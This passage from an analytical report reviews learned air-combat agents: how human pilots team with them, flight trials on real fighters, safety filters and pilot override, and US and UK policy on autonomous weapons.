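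The Swiss and Chinese agents can neither make nor receive radio calls. The messages in the Dutch experiment would be easy to turn into speech, since each one gives an intention. "Evading", for example, is close to what a human wingman might say. A neural network that outputs only stick movements produces no such message. With a hierarchy, the aircraft could announce each change from attack to defence.

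But pilots also coordinate without speaking. They often know how to respond to one another's manoeuvres because they have practised them together. An agent's behaviour has to be steady enough for a human teammate to read in the same way. The three-dimensional Swiss commander selects a skill for at most 15 control decisions. If each decision lasts one simulation step of a hundredth of a second, it can switch skills more than six times a second, far too often for a human to follow. Liu and colleagues let an agent change its role only at fixed intervals, partly so that teammates can anticipate what it will do. They developed this for teams of agents, but it would probably help a human wingman more.

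People may also need to learn about an AI teammate before working with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025) tested this with 60 people who worked with an AI agent on a fast-paced simulated surveillance mission. One group read documentation about the agent, another trained alongside it, and a third got no preparation. Both kinds of preparation helped people form sophisticated team strategies sooner. The most useful information was how the agent made decisions and what it did better or worse than a human.

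Reading the documentation worked fastest, but it made people so cautious that they missed high scores. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining documentation with structured practice and free experimentation. A squadron could easily do the same with a learned wingman, although the surveillance task lacks the speed and danger of air combat.

No known study has put people into large teams of learned air combat agents and measured how well those people fought or what they learned. The Swiss link to VR-Forces lets several people join such teams, but Selmonaj, Schneider and colleagues report no trial with pilots and call this kind of interaction "relatively unexplored".

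For now, learned agents are easier to use as a red team than as wingmen, because an opponent's behaviour doesn't have to be easy to understand. The Swedish pilots thought synthetic teammates would be useful when too few people are available, and that a beginner, who is still learning to be a wingman, might gain more from a synthetic leader. They said that even if synthetic wingmen became as capable as people, pilots should still do their advanced training with their own unit, because those are the people they would fight beside.

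## What flights on real fighters show

A simulated fighter always moves as its flight model predicts, while a real one has controls that respond slightly late and sensors that lose their target. Flights on real aircraft therefore test whether an agent's behaviour depends on the simulator's errors. This matters even for agents that will be used only in simulators, because an agent that can handle a real F-16 will probably also cope with a different simulation of one.

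The flights also make it harder to separate a simulated opponent from a combat system, since a network that flies a red fighter in an exercise could fly an armed aircraft too. Most of the organisations running these trials want agents for combat, and they publish far less about their results than academic groups do.

### Dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 whose modified flight controls let it imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School flies it from Edwards Air Force Base in California. According to The Aviationist (2026), two groups of agents shared 12 flights in December 2022. Agents from the Air Force Research Laboratory fought beyond visual range against a simulated adversary. Agents from DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, the successor to the AlphaDogfight Trials, flew dogfights against computer-generated opponents.

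In 2023 the DARPA agents flew against F-16s with human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) describes a cautious build-up in which the agents first flew defensive manoeuvres and only later attacked nose to nose, when the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the 2,000 feet between them in 1.1 seconds.

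Safety pilots on board could disengage the agent but never had to during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but there were only 21 test flights. Even if all of them had included a dogfight, the absence of interventions would be consistent with a true intervention rate of up to 13 per cent of flights. The team also changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during testing, so the flights did not test one fixed system.

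The Air Force's account gives no score for the dogfights. James Valpiani, who commanded the Test Pilot School and later ran DARPA's next air combat programme, told Aerospace America that agents on the X-62A had "perfect" information and did not use live sensors. This advantage, which Heron's agent also had in the AlphaDogfight final, would make any score hard to interpret. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, written by a test pilot, adds that the aircraft had not yet faced non-cooperative adversaries. The dogfights tested whether learned flying works with real aerodynamics and delays, but not whether an agent can find an enemy that is trying to hide.

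### Centaur over the Baltic

The next trials tested combat beyond visual range. In May and June 2025, Saab flew a Gripen E fighter with Helsing's agent Centaur, which had learned by self-play. According to Helsing (2025), once the pilot switched Centaur on, it flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire simulated weapons. A safety pilot could take back control at any time.

Saab (2025) reports three flights. On the third, Centaur used data from the Gripen E's own sensors to fly against a real, crewed Gripen D. An airborne early-warning aircraft gave both sides more data, according to TWZ. The team varied the starting distances, speeds and angles, and cut off the command-and-control data in some engagements.

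Cutting off data is a good way to test whether an agent's tactics depend on information it might not have in war. But the companies did not publish how often Centaur won with and without the data, or how often the pilot disagreed with a cue to fire. The second figure would help anyone designing a human approval step.

Helsing and Saab claim much more than the published evidence supports. Helsing credits Centaur with "human-level capabilities" in complex missions. Marcus Wandt, a Saab executive and test pilot who flew with it, told reporters that a human pilot could no longer be sure of beating an AI-supported opponent. Wandt's judgement deserves some weight, but neither company has released a win rate or the results of a human pilot flying the same engagements. The flights do show that a neural network can fly a front-line type of fighter using its real sensors, and that the two companies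 needed less than six months to achieve this.

### Dodging missiles that were not there

In the Have Remy project, Test Pilot School students and Lockheed Martin trained agents to evade missiles. Two participants, flight test engineer James Wang and fighter pilot Young Wu, gave Aerospace America unusually detailed accounts of what happened on board.

Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents in simplified simulations with randomised physics. The best agents moved on to more detailed simulations, and students sat in a simulator cockpit to watch the manoeuvres they would later experience in the air. At least five agents reached the final stage, which consisted of about six flights of the X-62A in autumn 2025.

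A crew of two took off manually, then chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet and started the run. A live, virtual and constructive system generated a simulated missile, and the agent flew the real aircraft to escape it. The crew took back control once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit, or exceeded a safety limit, and could then start another run. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or about 17 per flight if there were six flights.

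Most of the manoeuvres were familiar to Wu, such as rolling upside down and pulling, or weaving. But to turn left, one agent banked right and pushed the nose away, so that the crew floated out of their seats. Pushing reverses the wings' lift, so the aircraft does turn left, and an agent that has never been penalised for negative g has no incentive to avoid it. Wang called the flight "extremely nauseating", though an instructor watching the same turn in a simulator might have noticed only an odd bank angle.

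Whether that turn would be a flaw in a training opponent depends on which enemy it represents. A human pilot would rarely fly the turn because it can make people on board sick, but an uncrewed aircraft doesn't have that limit.

The participants wanted to know whether behaviour learned in simulation would carry over to the aircraft. They stressed that they were not testing whether the agents escaped, which was impossible in some scenarios. All agreed that the behaviour did carry over, and Lockheed Martin calls the transfer "robust". However, the public accounts leave out how far the flown paths differed from the simulated ones and how many runs ended because an agent broke a safety limit.

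The project may well have the first of those figures. According to The Aviationist, the students gave feedback on monitoring algorithms that compare an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. Training centres need the same kind of comparison when they move an agent between simulators. Lockheed Martin's engineers also used the flights to correct their simulation and sent updated agents to the aircraft within hours.

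### Live sensors and ordinary F-16s

Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes an April 2026 test, called Have Heat, in which an agent used live data from an infrared pod to steer the X-62A and intercept a target. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports a total of 27 intercepts against a T-38 jet in eight flights.

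An infrared sensor detects heat and does not measure distance directly, so this was harder than steering towards a known position. It is unclear how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to get away.

There is only one X-62A, and DARPA wanted the agents in its AI Reinforcements (AIR) programme to fly aircraft like those in ordinary squadrons, so it and the Air Force equipped a handful of F-16s with a kit called VENOM. The kit gives an agent control of the flight surfaces and engine thrust, and access to the sensors, without changing the jet's core software. The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reports that the agents had been practising in simulation since 2024, first one against one and then two against two.

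The modified aircraft began flying from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, initially to check that they were safe. In July a test pilot took off, handed control to an agent, and took it back to land. DARPA (2026) fairly describes this as a milestone for the infrastructure, and does not mention an opponent or a tactical result.

Valpiani told Aerospace America that all earlier DARPA and Air Force work on AI combat agents had used some simulation in place of what a human pilot experiences. That is slightly overstated, because Have Heat had used a live sensor three months earlier. The F-16s should still go further than Have Heat, because their agents will get the same sensors, communications and missile models as human pilots in training. An agent that learned to fight under those conditions could be an unusually realistic opponent for students, although DARPA intends its agents for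 uncrewed combat aircraft.

In autumn 2026 Saab revealed that it had its own agents. AIN's *Sweden's Saab Lifts Lid on AI Fighter Agent Development* (2026) reports that they had been flying on the Gripen E for around two years, which would mean they first flew before Centaur did. Their tasks included assessing and denying an area and judging battle damage. Peter Nilsson, who runs Saab's advanced programmes, said they were ready for operational deployment as soon as the customer could absorb them.

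Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* repeats Saab's statement that flight has "validated" the agents' ability to fight beyond visual range, but gives no number of engagements, win rate or failure rate. Saab says its new computing centre can run a one-hour flight test a billion times in the period its older processors needed for 1,200. That will speed up learning, but if the simulator has an error, the agents will train with that error in every run.

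### Keeping control in the air

In the X-62A, Centaur and Eglin trials, a pilot on board was the final safeguard. The VENOM kit lets the pilot change between human and AI control with one switch. A pilot 1.1 seconds from a collision hardly has time to use the switch, so close passes need a minimum distance that software enforces or that both sides agree on beforehand.

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested software of this kind on the X-62A in September 2024. Their system, Guardrails, is a safety filter that takes over gradually. It constantly calculates what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. The smallest safety margin during that predicted turn is h. Guardrails then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

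$$u = (1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{pilot}} + \lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}$$

The constant β sets how early the system steps in. When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot flies normally. When the margin reaches zero, λ is 1 and the backup manoeuvre takes over completely. Suppose a pilot pushing towards the minimum height asks for 0.5g and the backup turn needs 2g. The aircraft receives a command of 0.8g when λ is 0.2, and 1.7g when λ is 0.8.

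The tests covered limits on g, height and position, separately and together. In one test, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet, but the aircraft stayed between them. Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights.

The g limit held less exactly. In the mathematical model, keeping the command between 0.2g and 4g guarantees that the aircraft stays in that range too. In flight, the measured load went past the limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. Singletary and colleagues reasonably count this as a success, but the model's guarantee did not fully hold in flight. A human flew every test, so the tests don't show whether Guardrails can restrain an agent, which might push against a limit for longer or in stranger ways. In April 2026, a second X-62A programme, Have Holidays, tested rules for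 keeping autonomous aircraft within limits set by an operator, but the Air Force has released no results.

DARPA also limits risk by adding difficulties one at a time. Valpiani's plan for the F-16s starts with basic dogfighting, then moves to single opponents at growing distances, two against two, and finally four against four, adding electronic warfare and simulated missiles during the progression. New human pilots may need one to two years to become proficient at four against four. Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US* confirms that the move from single aircraft to groups is still a plan.

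This order makes it easier to find the cause of a failure, as long as the agent stays the same between stages. If developers retrain it for two against two, they should repeat at least some of the single-aircraft tests, because retraining can damage skills the agent already had.

### Announcements and measurements

The table compares the figures that each organisation has published with the claims it makes.

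| Trial | Published figures | Claims that go further |
|---|---|---|
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | 21 flights; no use of the safety switch in dogfights | Learned agents can fly safely and responsibly |
| Centaur on the Gripen E, 2025 | Three flights, one against a crewed Gripen D | Human-level ability in complex missions |
| Have Remy, 2025 | More than 100 test points | Robust transfer from simulation to flight |
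| Have Heat, April 2026 | 27 intercepts in eight flights | A step towards AI control of several sensors and aircraft |
| F-16s at Eglin, July 2026 | An agent controlled the aircraft in flight | An efficient way to develop dominant combat AI |
| Saab's own agents, 2026 | About two years of test flights | Ready for operational deployment |

The flights are good evidence that learned behaviour can carry over to a real fighter. Several teams have achieved this with different agents and aircraft, and at least some of the agents used live sensors.

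Flights on real fighters are weak evidence of tactical skill. Judging skill would require win rates against opponents who can act freely, and human pilots' results in the same situations. The flights also reveal little about rare failures. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an agent fails dangerously in fewer than one flight in 1,000, a team would need about 3,000 flights in a row without such a failure, all with the same version of the agent. No air force will fly that many for each update, so confidence about rare cases has to come mostly from simulation, and flights can check the simulation's accuracy in only a sample of situations.

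None of the published accounts of these trials describes an agent releasing a real weapon. A correct cue to fire a simulated missile tests part of the decision to release a weapon, but not what happens when the missile is real and the target turns out to be an airliner.

### When the weapons are real

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not necessarily mean approving each shot. Senior officials must also approve most autonomous systems before development and again before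 fielding.

The 2023 version replaced one from 2012. Breaking Defense reports that it added ethical principles, a flowchart for officials and a working group, but no major new limits. The rules described here are those of 2023 and may be out of date. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. A Just Security article published while the update was pending called for tighter definitions because people routinely confuse the different kinds of autonomous weapon.

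The policy that Britain's Ministry of Defence set out in 2022 requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person can supervise the weapon as it operates or set limits on it beforehand. Like the American rule, this leaves room for a weapon that fires without a person approving each attack, and a great deal depends on what officials consider appropriate. There is no agreed international definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes.

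These weapons policies don't cover a simulated opponent, even in a live exercise, because its missiles can't hit anyone. The same network could fall into any of the categories below, depending on what an air force connects it to.

| Use of the network | Position under the 2023 US directive |
|---|---|
| Flies a red fighter in a simulator | Not covered, because there is no weapon |
| Flies an unarmed drone | Not covered, because the directive exempts unarmed platforms |
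| Flies an armed drone that attacks only targets chosen by a person | Semi-autonomous weapon system |
| Flies an armed drone and chooses its own targets | Autonomous weapon system, which normally needs senior approval |

An aircraft with a pilot on board would not be exempt, since the directive also covers crewed armed platforms. A network can also move down the table without any change to its weights if someone connects its "fire" output to a real missile. A developer's description of an agent as a training tool therefore does not settle how it should be regulated.

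The Congressional Research Service notes that a weapon system must be tested again if machine learning changes how it operates. A training centre may want its opponents to adapt every night, but on an armed aircraft, updates made within hours, like those in Have Remy, would have to wait for tests that take much longer.

### Should training agents fly combat aircraft?

Developers already plan to use agents on more than one kind of aircraft. DARPA intends to move AIR's agents from crewed F-16s to an uncrewed combat aircraft, and Saab's are meant for both crewed and uncrewed types. One possible aircraft for Saab's agents is the uncrewed A3-001, a concept that Saab showed as a full-scale model in August 2026, according to Jennings in *Saab showcases Swedish KFS future combat aircraft concept*. These agents were built for combat from the start, so reusing an agent built to train students in combat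 aircraft would be a further step.

The case for sharing one agent is partly that trainees would test it. They look for weaknesses in every opponent they meet, so an agent that hundreds of pilots have tried to beat has been through a test that few laboratories could arrange. Pilots would also know how it behaves. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026), Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary who rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it, argues that operators build trust in uncrewed aircraft over time, through simulations and exercises. Sharing one agent would also save money.

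An agent that makes a good training opponent has the wrong habits for combat. It imitates an enemy's doctrine and leaves openings for students to exploit. It may also have learned in a simulation with no airliners and no penalty for hitting friendly forces. Developers could retrain it to remove those habits, but what pilots had learned about the old agent might not apply to the retrained one.

The other objection to using the same agent in training simulators and combat aircraft is secrecy. An enemy who obtained a copy could train another agent to beat it, as researchers did with KataGo, and use the winning manoeuvre in war. Air forces would have to guard every simulator as closely as the aircraft, including those they share with contractors and allies.

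It seems better to reuse the simulators, tests and safety filters, but to train and approve the combat agent separately. Reusing a real aircraft's software in the simulator makes more sense when the simulated aircraft represents the air force's own drone. Unlike a simulated human wingman, which is always an imitation, a simulated drone can run the same software as the real one, so its decisions will match as long as the simulator gives it the same information. Pilots who will fly beside such drones have good reason to practise with an exact copy, even though the copy would need the same protection as the aircraft itself.
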